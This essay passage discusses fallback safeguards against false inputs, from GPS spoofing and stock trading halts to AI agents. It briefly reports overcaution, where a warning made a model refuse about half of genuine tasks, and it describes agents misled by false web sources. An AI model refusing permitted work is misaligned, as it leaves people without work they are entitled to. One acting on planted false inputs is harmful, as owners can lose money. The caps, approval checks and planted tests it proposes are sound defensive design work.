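Airline crews face a similar uncertainty. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (Franklin, 2026), a notice on the European aviation safety agency's website, explains that they may not know at first whether the trouble is a fault in their own aircraft or affects the whole area. A radio call can settle this, since other crews may have reported the same problem to the controller.

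### Jammertest

At Jammertest, an annual exercise in Norway, the authorities transmit hundreds of jamming and spoofing signals around the Arctic village of Bleik in one week. In 2026 simple receivers were "constantly fooled", according to ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026). Map apps showed phones in lakes or out at sea, and smartwatches showed the wrong time.

Specialised equipment did better. It obtained position fixes with Galileo's encrypted test signal, and early results suggest that receivers could pick up two of ESA's experimental low-orbit satellites even during interference. ESA is reporting on its own programmes, though, and it describes successes without giving failure rates for commercial receivers. The exercise is therefore good evidence that cheap receivers are still easy to fool, but weaker evidence of how much protection better ones give.

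The false helicopter tracks that TechSpot describes come from the 2024 exercise. In another test at that exercise, engineers gradually strengthened a false signal over about 40 minutes, and the position shown on the map moved out to sea. To measure the effect on timekeeping, the engineers compared an exposed clock with one linked by optical fibre to a receiver outside the test area. Power grids and phone networks can use such links or local atomic clocks as a fallback, though these cost money.

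Detection alone also doesn't always determine what a machine should do. In the chip maker u-blox's own tests at the 2025 exercise, its receiver raised alerts while continuing to supply accurate positions. The company advises users to treat positions supplied during an alert with caution. Unlike a sailor, a machine needs a rule for being cautious, such as keeping twice the usual distance from a reef while the alert lasts.

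### Why some equipment stays wrong

A machine may have to keep using its fallback after the attack ends. AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024) quotes the group's finding that terrain warning systems do not work properly after spoofing, even when GPS coverage has returned.

Several things can make errors persist after spoofing ends. A receiver stores the date and the satellites' orbits to help it find their signals quickly, and false values can stay in its memory. A hybrid inertial unit may have used false positions to adjust its own sensors. A machine may also reject genuine positions because they disagree with an estimate that is already wrong. If spoofing has moved the estimate by 40 kilometres, and the machine ignores any position more than 5 kilometres from it, it will ignore every genuine one. A restart can clear some of these errors, but a crew can't safely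 restart every system in flight.

The pilots' trust may not recover either. CANSO warns that crews who have had repeated false terrain warnings may ignore a real one.

AI agents have a similar weakness in their notes. If an agent saves a false figure from a web page, later correcting the page does not change the note. The operator can find and delete everything that depends on the figure only if the agent recorded the figure's source.

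### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have long used automatic fallbacks. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day. A separate rule keeps trades in the largest shares within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

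The most encouraging case is the Flash Crash of 2010. An exchange paused trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, and the price stopped falling and began to recover. Many individual shares had no such pause and went on to trade at absurd prices. Afterwards the exchanges cancelled about 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash, but let trades below that threshold stand.

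China had the opposite experience in January 2016. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits on the first day, and three days later the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. Many observers think that traders rushed to sell before the halt could trap them, although bad economic news also explains some of the selling.

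American stock trading halted four times in March 2020. An industry working group, whose members included the exchanges that run the system, found that the halts had calmed the market without causing such a rush. On three of the four days the index still closed below the level at which trading had stopped, but those falls reflected real news about the pandemic, and halts are not meant to prevent falls of that kind. The evidence remains suggestive because nobody can rerun a crash without the halt.

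A trading halt helps against a false input only if the error is exposed before trading resumes. The Associated Press disowned its false tweet within five minutes, so a 15-minute halt would have been long enough, but the market's 1% fall was far too small to trigger one. Halts are riskier on lending platforms. If a platform stops seizing collateral because a price looks false, but the price is real, the collateral may lose value until it no longer covers the debt.

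### Limits on what an agent may do

An AI agent that doubts a source can decline the task, but it may then decline genuine tasks too. In the experiment by Kanaan and colleagues, the warning that made Gemini-3.6-Flash refuse most false notices also made it leave about half of the genuine tasks undone. Refusing only part of a task is often better. For example, an agent that finds two different figures for a fine can report both with their sources and not send the payment.

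A machine can also look for a second source, though telling a model to verify evidence helped only modestly in the *DRNOISE* test. A firmer method is to have ordinary software block any large payment until a named second source has confirmed it, whether or not the model has doubts.

Caps limit the damage even when nobody doubts the input. The most that a false source can cost is

s·r·T·N

where s is the largest action allowed, r the number of actions an hour, T the hours until someone notices, and N the number of agents that read the source. An agent limited to six payments an hour of at most $500 can lose $1,500 in half an hour. If 10,000 such agents read the same source, they can lose $15 million. Each owner would consider the cap strict, so a bank or platform that serves many agents needs a cap on their combined total as well. A cap also has a cost in a genuine emergency. An agent that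 can sell only $500 of shares every ten minutes will protect its owner poorly in a real crash.

Reversible actions give people time to correct mistakes. An agent can save an email as a draft, keep the old version of a file or hold a payment for a day. Holding payments makes honest recipients wait, and a dishonest buyer may receive the goods and then cancel the payment.

Shah and Ozgur, Zhu and colleagues, and Kanaan and colleagues did not test caps, delays or reversibility. The maximum loss under a cap is easy to calculate if software outside the model enforces the cap. Finding out how much useful work these limits would prevent requires experiments.

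### Asking a person to approve

Human approval is the most commonly proposed fallback, and the usual objection is that people who see too many requests stop reading them. The best-known evidence comes from hospitals, where a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts on their computers. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Neither figure proves carelessness, because many of the alerts were irrelevant and most of the coding requests were presumably fine. But if one request in a thousand is harmful, a person who handles 200 a day will see a harmful one about every five days, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare.

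This is a good reason to ask less often. An operator can let small, reversible actions go ahead and send only large or irreversible ones to a person. That would not have been enough for Waymo, where each request was reasonable but they all came at once. If 10,000 agents each ask for a three-minute review after the same alarm, they create 500 hours of work. The operator also has to decide what the agents do while they wait.

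A second objection is that the person may be reading the same false feed. If an agent asks permission to sell because the price has dropped to 48, and the approval screen takes its price from the same source, the sale will look correct. The person might know that there has been no bad news, but that is a weak check. The screen should therefore show a price from a different source. Even then, the person may ignore it, as some of the student pilots ignored a correct speed on another instrument.

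Operators can test whether approvers catch false requests. Airports project images of weapons onto X-ray screens to find out whether their staff notice them. The operator of an AI agent could mix known false requests with real ones and count how many the approvers reject. The software would have to block every planted request, even those the approvers accept.
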